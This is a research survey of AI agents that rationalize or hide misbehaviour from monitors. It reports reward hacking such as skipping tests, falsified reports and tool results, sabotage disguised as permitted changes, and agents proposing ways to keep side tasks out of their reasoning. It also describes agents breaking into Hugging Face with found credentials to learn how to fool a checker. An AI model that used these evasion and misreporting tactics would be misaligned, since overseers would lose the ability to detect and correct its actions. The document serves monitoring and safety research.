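Earlier research held the question fixed and changed which answer an advocate defended. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that the judge could not read. A single advocate, which had read the story, argued for one of two answers, and the judge could question it. The advocate defended the right answer in one trial and the wrong one in another, so the judge could learn nothing from which side it took. The judge could learn something from its quotations, because a tool confirmed which of them appeared in the story.

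Model judges chose correctly 54% of the time under this arrangement, barely better than 48% with no advice. Human judges chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 60% with no advice. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, the judges' accuracy fell, because the added persuasiveness helped advocates of wrong answers more than advocates of right ones. A model judge that could read the story itself reached 92.5%, so direct evidence was much more useful than a one-sided summary.

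*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images. In one version, the advocate argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to an agent that believes its own excuse. The advocate was right on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type, but the weaker judges found it equally convincing when it was wrong, so their agreement gave no information about whether an answer was correct. Adding a second advocate to argue the other side made judges better at rejecting the first one's mistakes, but they also accepted somewhat fewer of its correct answers.

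Even then, more capable models were generally better judges, and later studies give this some support. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models acting as legal judges were harder to persuade, apparently because they formed their own view of the case, though some arguments still moved them strongly. Legal questions of this kind have no agreed answer, so the study can't show when a change of mind was a mistake. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) avoided this problem by using mathematics. It added persuasive language to incorrect solutions, and all 14 judges tended to give them higher marks. GPT-4o resisted best, but the scores it gave still rose by up to 4.2%.

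Stronger judges have remained vulnerable when they hear only one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate more accurately with a correct adviser and much less accurately with a confidently wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4's results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) are consistent with a judge that defers to a lone advocate regardless of what it believed beforehand. When the Gemini and Claude Opus judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had an advocate's case to read, most of their errors came from accepting plausible wrong answers. Without one, they tried to work out the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a correct one.

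More capable judges show less of this weakness, but they still have it. Capability probably helps most where the judge can solve the problem itself, because it can then check the advocate's case against its own answer. A monitor often can't do this. For example, however capable it is, it can't tell from a delete command alone whether the table's owner gave permission.

### Text written to order

In most of these experiments, the misleading text was written on instruction, and a real agent might write something less effective. The rewriting model in *A False Average* saw the whole run, including outputs the agent had not yet received when it wrote the original. This hindsight made the rewrites slightly harder to catch. On 50 hacks, the monitor caught 2% of these rewrites, compared with 12% of rewrites produced one step at a time without hindsight.

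Researchers also tested live agents from three developers on 27 tasks, telling them to hack and to describe their work as honest. The monitor, using a threshold set separately on each agent's honest work, caught all 127 resulting hacks. It still caught 124 after the researchers applied their own rewrite. Nearly all of these hacks were visible in the actions, so the drop from 96% to 4% remains a laboratory result. The thresholds that caught these hacks also flagged 8% of honest solutions for two of the agents and 26% for the third. The test doesn't show what a model would write after training had rewarded motivated reasoning.

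Fixing the actions isolates the effect of the stated reasons, but a real agent controls both. It might choose an action that is easier to excuse, which would make a monitor's task harder than in these experiments. The web agents in *Gaming the Judge* could not alter the sites they used, but an agent that edits files can sometimes change the evidence as well as its explanation.

How many hacks the monitor catches also depends on which text it reads. Shiromani and Richter rewrote the reasoning that agents display beside each command, which can differ from a model's private thinking. They had both kinds of text for 13 of the harder live hacks. At the threshold from the main experiment, the monitor caught 11 when it read the unaltered private thinking and 5 when it read the rewritten display. No one had tried to disguise the private thinking, so this small comparison is little evidence of how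 the monitor would do against an agent that hides its purpose there as well.

All nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newer monitor in *A False Average*, had standing instructions not to take the agent's claims at face value, and its score on hacks that were visible in the actions fell by only about 8 points after the rewrite. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-4o's 27-point rise probably overstates how often a newer monitor will excuse visible misbehavior.

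## Measurements of what models leave out of their reasoning and reports

Researchers who measure concealment usually design their experiments so that they know what really happened. Some plant an influence, as Dhoot did with wrong answers to questions, and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Others let an agent work in a simulated office that logs every action, then compare the log with the agent's report.

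### Following a hint and hiding it

Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 10% of the time without a hint, and 40% of the time when researchers place that answer beside the question as a hint. The hint explains about 30 of the 40 percentage points, but nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. Dhoot reduced this uncertainty by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this roughly halved how often the model appeared to follow hints it had to compute, presumably because it had been guessing on many of the discarded questions.

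Such a test yields two rates. The follow rate is how often the model switches to the planted answer, and the concealment rate is the share of those switches in which it doesn't mention the hint. Multiplying the two rates can give the same result for very different models. For example, a model that follows 50% of its hints and conceals 20% of those switches follows a hint silently on 10% of questions. So does a model that follows 12.5% of its hints and conceals 80% of those switches. A chain-of-thought monitor could catch 80% of the first model's switches but only 20% of the second's.

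Across Dhoot's 11 models, the rates of hint-following and concealment showed no clear relationship. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle for concealment. GPT-5.5 concealed most often, although hints influenced it only moderately. Eleven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a developer can't use one rate as a substitute for the other.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six small and medium-sized open models with eight kinds of hint, measuring how often the hints changed the models' answers and how often the models mentioned them. The researchers estimated the rate of silent hint-following by multiplying the share of answers that switched by the share of all responses that left the hint out. This estimate averaged 16% to 23%, depending on the model, and rose to between 29%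 and 45% when the hint offered information that the model was not supposed to use. These figures may be too low, because the second share includes responses in which the model kept its original answer. If a model mentions hints mainly when it rejects them, its true rate of silent hint-following is higher than the estimate.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee detection either. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model wrote openly that it was relying on an answer in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. They estimated that the monitor missed a switched answer in only 1% to 4% of cases, but wrongly flagged a model that had kept its original answer in 31% to 59%.

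### Scoring how well a monitor can read a model

To avoid rewarding a trigger-happy monitor of this kind, OpenAI scored misses and false alarms together in the monitorability evaluations that it published in December 2025. The suite contains 13 evaluations of three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
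- In a process test, the problem has only a few valid routes to a solution, which experts list beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score, called g-mean², is the product of the share of positive cases that the monitor recognizes and the share of negative cases that it clears:

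g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 25% of bad actions and flags 5% of acceptable ones scores 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.71. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor.

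In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. This stage of training, which rewards a model for good results, could plausibly have made models harder to read, for example because limits on reasoning length encourage a model to write less. OpenAI cautioned that two runs can't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

A larger model does more computation for each piece of text it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation or a slight loss of ability, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained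 each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison.

OpenAI also asked models about their answers afterwards, for example whether they had used a hint. The monitor's score improved more when it could read the chain of thought a model wrote in response to the question than when it saw only the model's reply. The models evidently revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies, so a monitor that reads only an agent's reports misses some of what the agent would reveal in its reasoning.

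### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

That qualification applies better to Astra's skill at evasion than to the whole decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results from the December evaluation suite, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought or read the full record. It scored higher when the monitor read only its actions.

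Most of the gap for the chain-of-thought monitor arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. The part of the gap due to shorter reasoning gives no sign that Astra intended to hide anything.

Yang and colleagues earlier found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They applied eight methods, four meant to shorten the model's reasoning and four meant to extend it. Longer output correlated with more mentions of the hint (0.63) and less silent hint-following (−0.63). If each method counts as one data point, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. But the direction matches OpenAI's results, so developers who shorten reasoning to save money have a reason to measure how it affects their monitors.

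In two environments, OpenAI found that the gap remained even between equally long chains of thought, so length didn't fully explain Astra's results. The planted influence shifted the model's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described a workaround as a normal way of organizing the code, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate hiding. A low monitorability score can therefore reflect rationalization as well as concealment, because a model can give a plausible false reason in place of the real one.

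In the adversarial tests, OpenAI told the models to carry out sabotage alongside a genuine coding task and to hide it from the monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor tailored to the test caught almost all the sabotage when it read the full record. OpenAI published one run in which Astra got past a specialized monitor that had the full record. Astra presented an unauthorized change as a permitted test, and the monitor did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. Astra had been told to hide the sabotage, but it succeeded by rationalizing an action that the monitor could see.

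OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chains of thought on request, such as by writing only in lowercase. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model would probably need this ability to conceal its reasoning deliberately, though it can have the ability without hiding anything. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, so the reassuring training results from December 2025 may not apply to newer models. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model's thoughts can teach it to hide its intent. That cause of concealment is less likely here, because OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text.

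Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning, so hard problems are less likely to force it to write down its working. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little written reasoning, but that category grows as models learn to do more without it. Monitorability seems to have kept declining. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that both new models are more likely to omit known obstacles when they report on their work.

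### What models proposed after noticing a monitor

Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026), in *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, studied whether agents can work out that a monitor is reading their reasoning. They gave five models an office task and a harmful side task, and told them to complete both without the monitor noticing the side task. They also told the agents that the monitor could not see their private reasoning. An agent could discover otherwise only from side effects of the monitoring, such as blocked actions or delays. The researchers counted an agent as having noticed if it wrote that its reasoning was or might be observed.

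The published percentages imply that noticing occurred in only about 2% of the 10,000 episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for roughly four fifths of those cases, and its rate ranged from zero to 25% depending on the task and the side effect. Claude Opus 4.5, generally the more capable model, noticed far less often.

Jalilifard and colleagues then sorted Sonnet's responses in 29 of the episodes in which it had noticed. The model proposed keeping the side task out of its reasoning in 12 of them (41.4%), disguising its actions as ordinary work in 8, probing what the monitor reacted to in 3, returning to the legitimate task for a while in 3, postponing the side task in 2, and overloading the monitor in 1. Sonnet noticed in about 175 episodes, judging by the paper's percentages. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose these 29, so the shares may not be typical even of Sonnet.

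None of the six responses defends the side task as acceptable. Disguising an action comes closest to rationalization, because the monitor might see the action and accept its innocent appearance. The instructions mentioned justifying suspicious steps as well as hiding them, so the agents could have done either. But an agent that has just concluded that somebody is reading its thoughts has an obvious reason to consider hiding them, and the researchers had asked for secrecy from the start. The count is therefore weak evidence of which strategy an agent would choose without such instructions.

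These are also counts of proposals, and the paper gives no success rate for any of them. An agent that writes down a plan to conceal its reasoning reveals the plan to any monitor that reads the reasoning. If an agent noticed the monitor and hid its thoughts without first saying so, the researchers would not have recorded that it noticed.

### Reports that contradict the log

An agent's final report is easier to check if there is an accurate log. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of simulated office tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a certain action. The software logged every action, and a judge model compared the agent's report with the log. The researchers tested four open models and focused on violations that agents committed after reading the deciding fact.

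| Agent | Episodes with a violation | Reports that were false after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

The agent that broke the rules most often was the least likely to lie about it. With only four agents, this could be a coincidence, but it again shows that developers need to measure misbehaviour and concealment separately. Forgetfulness explains few of the false reports. When Fayyazi and colleagues inserted the true activity log just before the report, the rate of false reports in one group of episodes fell only from 80% to 71%.

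Some agents requested permission after they had acted, as though the action were still pending. If the approver refused, the agent could report that it had been unable to go ahead. In 1,081 violations by three agents, 70% of the reports were false when the agent had made such a late request, compared with 8% when it had not. Much of that gap reflects differences between agents, since Muse often made late requests but lied about 70% of the time with or without one. After adjusting for the agent and the task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

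Someone who reads only the report cannot see such a violation, but the log shows that the action came before the request. Fayyazi and colleagues studied published runs of a customer-service test and found a form of rationalization in older commercial agents. In 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. It never did so before the 667 permitted changes. A false justification would thus be strong evidence of a violation, but only for a monitor that could tell it was false.

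The same study compared a detector that reads activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, with two monitors that read text. The activation detector is a simple formula that the researchers fitted to earlier episodes. One text monitor was a classifier trained on the agent's text, and the other was a language model that read the chain of thought. The table gives the chance that each one scored a randomly chosen bad case above a comparable good one, so a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

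| What the detector had to predict | Activation detector | Trained text classifier | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation, just after the agent read the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A violation, just before the action | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| A false report, with no pressure to hide anything | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| A false report, after an instruction to hide reasoning about permissions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

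The chain-of-thought monitor scored only about a third of the cases, so its figures in the table are not exactly comparable with the others. In a direct comparison, the activation detector beat it at two of the four points. Just after the agent read the deciding fact, the detector led by 0.065 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12), though neither did much better than guessing. After the instruction to hide reasoning, the detector led by 0.16 (0.01 to 0.28), but the trained text classifier came within 0.03 of the detector, a gap that could easily be chance. Activations seem most useful when an agent is holding back its reasoning. However, the paper's headline claim that they beat chain-of-thought monitors under that pressure does not extend to every monitor that reads text.

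A stronger argument for the activation detector is that it needs little computation. Fayyazi and colleagues calculate that the amount is negligible, while their chain-of-thought monitor used at least four times as much computation as the agent's own turn. When the detector flagged an action, they altered the agent's internal state before it acted, and if the detector raised another flag, they asked an approver. For three of the agents combined, this reduced the share of episodes with a misreported violation from 9.6% to 1.1%, mostly by preventing the violation. They did not test agents trained to hide from the detector, and they cite other work in which models trained to do so evaded similar detectors.

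### Hidden actions that no experimenter planted

All these measurements depend on an influence that somebody planted or a log of what the model did. In ordinary use, nobody plants the influence, and even the log may be unreliable, as the altered transcripts from the Hugging Face attack showed. Researchers then have to rely on the monitor to count the misbehaviour, so the count leaves out whatever the monitor fails to detect.

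OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol has this problem. The company replayed 54,218 of its internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence that Astra behaves better. But if the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 40% of Astra's bad actions and 80% of Sol's, the true totals would be about 85 for Astra and 91 for Sol, a much smaller difference. Those catch rates are hypothetical. Astra's actions were easier to read than Sol's in separate monitorability tests, so the monitor could instead have caught a larger share of Astra's bad actions, in which case the counts would understate Astra's improvement.

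A test with known answers is more informative. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task in which Apollo could check the data labels they produced. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. This is evidence that Astra improved on this task. Apollo gave the low rates little weight, partly because in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation.

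OpenAI would need to know what share of Astra's unprompted bad actions its monitor catches before it could use the monitor's flags to estimate how often the model misbehaves. The monitor's catch rate on sabotage that OpenAI ordered is only a rough guide to that share, because a model acting for its own reasons might choose different actions and hide them differently.

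## What training teaches models to do with their reasons

Training studies can show what a model does when nobody has told it to deceive anyone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This also reinforces any reasoning that preceded a high score, so misleading reasoning can become more common. Whether that reasoning contains excuses or omissions seems to depend on what is rewarded.

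### Rewarding an answer and then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to give answers that they later told it to avoid. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with 300 harmful requests. For 288 choices between a safe option and a gamble, they trained one model to recommend the safe option and another to recommend the gamble. They did the same for 299 choices between a reward now and a larger one later, which made five settings in all.

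In each round of training, each model wrote 16 responses to every question, reasoning before answering. The researchers kept the highest-scoring response as an example to follow and the lowest-scoring one as an example to avoid. The models usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

The researchers then tested each model on about 60 new questions, this time with a list of principles in its instructions that opposed its training. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate rewards was now told to recommend the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The more training the models had received, the less often they followed the principles, and the more they argued in their reasoning that the forbidden answer complied with them.

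One model had to choose between a fine sword now and a legendary one in a year. It recommended the fine sword, arguing that the legendary one might disappoint and that the model might not need a sword in a year. Another model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people into fighting racism.

Howe and Carroll measured the trend by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model from Google, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One author independently rated 50 examples, matching Gemini's score in 27 and coming within one point in 46. All 50 came from one setting and one round, so the check is weaker evidence about the other four settings.

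The paired settings are the most informative part of the design because they show that each model argued for whatever training had rewarded. The model trained to like gambles argued for gambling under principles that called for caution, and the model trained to be cautious argued for caution under principles that called for risk. A monitor designed to account for this would treat the arguments as evidence about the model's training, not about whether the answer complied with the principles.

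One objection is that the instructions encouraged excuses, because in the four settings without harmful requests the model had to say which answer it thought correct before working through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes its whole response in one go, so it can already take the principles into account when it gives its answer. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more often on average, but compliance still fell during training in most settings. The trend was the same for harmful requests, where the instructions did not ask for an answer first.

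None of this shows that the models meant to persuade anyone. The training included no monitor, so a model gained nothing by convincing one. Training had made one answer very likely, and the instructions required the model to discuss the principles. That may be enough to produce a forced argument that the answer fits the principles.

### How the reasoning won over a small monitor

Howe and Carroll then used the original Llama model, without the extra training, as a monitor. They had it judge each answer twice, first from the principles and the answer alone, and then with the model's reasoning as well. They counted the answers that broke the principles and that the monitor flagged on the first reading but passed on the second. This excludes violations the monitor would have missed anyway, so inattention can't account for the result. By the careful-reader test, these are clear cases of rationalization,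 since the monitor had both the rule and the answer that broke it.

The count rose over the course of training in all five settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor instead, the reasoning misled it on at most two of about 60 answers in any setting, at any point in training. The sword case was one of these mistakes. Gemini reasoned through it and accepted that an immediate, certain benefit could count as the more enduring one.

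The rising count is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because violations also became more common during training, which gave the monitor more chances to be wrong. If the reasoning persuaded the monitor to pass one violation in five throughout training, a rise in violations from 10 to 50 of the 60 answers would raise the count from 2 to 10 without the reasoning becoming more persuasive. The count also leaves out any answers that the monitor passed at first and flagged after reading the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning did more harm than good overall. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. The comparison does establish that a small monitor can recognize a violation and then be persuaded by the reasoning to pass it.

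The experiment also does not isolate the effect of a monitor's size. Besides being larger, Gemini reasoned before it answered and came from a different developer, whereas the small monitor was the same model the trained ones started from. Any of these differences could explain part of Gemini's resistance.

Howe and Carroll doubt that developers can afford to run large reasoning monitors on everything, and say that companies commonly use monitors much smaller than the models they watch. It is cheaper to run a small monitor first and send only what it flags to a larger one, but the larger monitor then never sees the violations that the small one wrongly excuses. Suppose the small monitor would flag 70 of 100 violations from the answers alone, but excuses 20 of those when it also reads the reasoning. The larger monitor then receives only 50, though it might have caught the other 20.

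One remedy the experiment suggests is to have the small monitor judge every answer both with and without the reasoning, and escalate whenever the verdicts differ. That rule would have sent every case in Howe and Carroll's count to the larger monitor. However, the small monitor would have to judge each answer twice, and it would escalate some acceptable answers that the reasoning had correctly led it to approve.

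### An agent that announced its cheating

Outcome rewards can also produce candid reasoning. While OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time, the model found two ways of cheating that worked on nearly all its coding tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the software skip the tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) used these two hacks to test a monitor built on GPT-4o. Both hacks left recognizable strings in the code, so a simple text search could find them afterwards and provide the correct answers for checking the monitor.

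The monitor caught 60% of the hacks when it read only actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the chain of thought. The share of its flags that were correct fell slightly, from 81% to 77%, though these figures are rough because some of the supposed false alarms were other kinds of cheating.

GPT-4o was also the judge that accepted so many failed web tasks after researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning. It succeeded here largely because the agent often wrote openly that it was going to cheat. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one when they undid the model's changes to the tests. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought. Nobody changed the monitor during training, but its catch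 rate rose until it was nearly perfect because the agent became more open about cheating.

### Putting the monitor's verdict into the reward

Baker and colleagues then required the agent to pass the tests without triggering the monitor to earn its reward. The agent cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The table compares the catch rates from both experiments.

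| Agent and its reward | What the monitor read | Cheating caught |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced model, rewarded for results | Actions and outputs | 60% |
| Advanced model, rewarded for results | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 95% |
| Less advanced model, rewarded for results | Chain of thought only | Nearly 100% |
| Less advanced model, also rewarded for not triggering the monitor | Chain of thought only | Nearly 0% |

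This training produced the agent that disabled a test under a bland comment, while the agent rewarded only for results had written openly that it would skip the tests. A drop in cheating does not make up for the lost openness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent makes 1,000 attempts. The open agent cheats 600 times and the monitor catches 98% of the cases, so it misses 12. The other agent cheats 300 times, but the monitor catches only 2%, so it misses 294. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags would see them fall from 588 to 6 and conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

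At first, the agent under pressure wrote more genuine solutions and cheated no more than the other agent. After about a quarter of the training, the share of its accepted solutions that cheated began to climb quickly. Baker and colleagues could see this turning point because they had built tasks with a known form of cheating. Developers can't measure cheating this way on ordinary tasks, so they would not know when to stop training.

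They also tried using the monitor as a filter, without training the agent on its verdicts. If the monitor flagged a solution, the agent tried again, up to 32 times. Halfway through training, the candid agent often used all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept. This uses a lot of compute and leaves the task undone, but the failure is easy to see. The share of this agent's cheating solutions that got through the filter stayed low.

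The researchers acknowledge that the result is limited, because their monitor never received the edits and the cheating was simple enough to need little written reasoning.

### Reward for the outcome and reward for looking innocent

OpenAI has suggested that an agent rewarded only for results would be so open because training punishes nothing in its chain of thought and reinforces whatever thoughts help it reach a rewarded answer. If disabling a test is the easiest route to the reward, thinking clearly about how to do it helps the model get there.

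That account fits the candid coding agent, but Howe and Carroll's models wrote excuses even though they also faced no direct pressure on their reasoning. The difference may be due to when the models received their rules. Throughout training, the coding agent had a rule against editing tests and earned reward for breaking it, so it could learn to ignore the rule altogether. Howe and Carroll's models were given their principles only after training, in instructions that required them to discuss each one. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models, tasks and training methods. A developer could test it by adding the principles at the start of training and seeing whether the excuses disappear.

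Whatever the explanation, the two kinds of reward left monitors with different problems. Training for the outcome left the evidence against the model in the record, and a better monitor recovered nearly all of it. When the model was trained to look innocent, even a better monitor would have found little in the record, so monitors needed another source of evidence, such as the edits.

However, a reward for looking innocent favours any text that lowers the monitor's score, whether or not it leaves out the plan. Baker and colleagues' monitor read only thoughts, so leaving out the plan was enough. If a monitor also reads the edits, an agent can't hide a disabled test by not mentioning it, and the reward might favour a good excuse instead. Training against a monitor that accepts excuses could then produce rationalizations fitted to that monitor, which would be more likely to fool it than the by-products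 that Howe and Carroll observed. Neither their experiment nor Baker and colleagues' tested this.

In both experiments, the cause is also more concentrated than it would be in ordinary training. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that contradicts its later instructions. They ask whether a model trained on data with 5% bad responses would show the same effect 5% of the time or learn to ignore the bad responses. They could not answer this from their experiments, which used an 8-billion-parameter model and five narrow settings.

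### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

In March 2025, OpenAI advised developers of advanced reasoning models against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. It suggested that a company that wants to show users policy-compliant reasoning can have a separate model summarize or clean up the chain of thought without changing the original. It advised extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

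The advice had become part of a broader set of guidelines by September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline would prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model.

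A grader can't reward or punish a thought it never reads, so the rule removes the direct pressure that made Baker and colleagues' agent hide its intent. Monitors may still read the chain of thought, as long as their verdicts don't affect the reward.

Companies have found the rule hard to keep. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to scan its training runs for such mistakes. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought was exposed to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and counts this as at least the second independent incident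 of its kind at Anthropic.

OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability from its own lapses, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. This is consistent with the 2025 experiment, because Baker and colleagues made the reward depend on the monitor's verdict. When a grader is scoring something else, the reasoning it happens to see may barely affect the score.

Even perfect compliance would not stop motivated reasoning. In four of Howe and Carroll's five settings, a simple check of the recommendation determined the score, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting. No grader read the arguments, but the excuses still appeared. A grader without access to the chain of thought may still read an agent's final report, and the reward can then favour reports that merely look innocent.

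Training can also affect a model's reasoning indirectly. Baker and colleagues point out that a model uses the same parameters for its thoughts and its answers, so training it to write acceptable answers may change its thoughts too. If users see summaries of the reasoning when they choose between responses, training on their choices may reward agreeable thoughts. The researchers expect both effects to be weaker than that of training against a monitor, but recommend studying them.

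Training may also give models more control over what they write in their chains of thought, even if it doesn't reward them for hiding anything. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study of more than 13 models in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut this control by more than a factor of ten. But by November, Pachocki's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text that other models have written. GPT-6 Astra gained control during training, which fits the later finding. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will remain candid in its private reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before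 release.

The rule also has a drawback, because a grader that can't read the chain of thought will sometimes reward cheating that only the chain of thought reveals, and training will then make that cheating more common. In OpenAI's 2025 run, the monitor without access to the reasoning missed 40% of the instances of the two hacks. Developers can limit the damage by using a chain-of-thought monitor to find flaws in the tasks and then fixing them, as OpenAI did with both hacks, without penalizing the thoughts that exposed them. Baker and colleagues warn that even this may slightly encourage concealment, because the fixes remove the hacks that the monitor detected while the others continue to be rewarded. They found no sign of this in their own training runs.

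## What agents did in real incidents

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the task and the pressure on the model, and often asked it to deceive. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and the transcripts preserve their reasoning. The attack is therefore the best available evidence of whether agents choose rationalization or concealment on their own.

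### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program, and was told to use only one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents a task they could not complete.

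OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them came across a message board that one agent had improvised inside a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the targets.

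The agents could have submitted those flags for full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was running no such check, but the agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. Part of that search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs and learn how the check worked. One agent found working login credentials on 10 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents, most of those then using the board, had joined the attack. Many stopped running early the next day, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

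The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they held. The record is unusually complete, but it mostly covers one model. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

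### Falsified results and open reasoning

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool results. The 20% figure is probably too low, because the model that searched for such cases used a narrow definition. Earlier, looser counts that also included other kinds of tampering with the scorer were around 50%.

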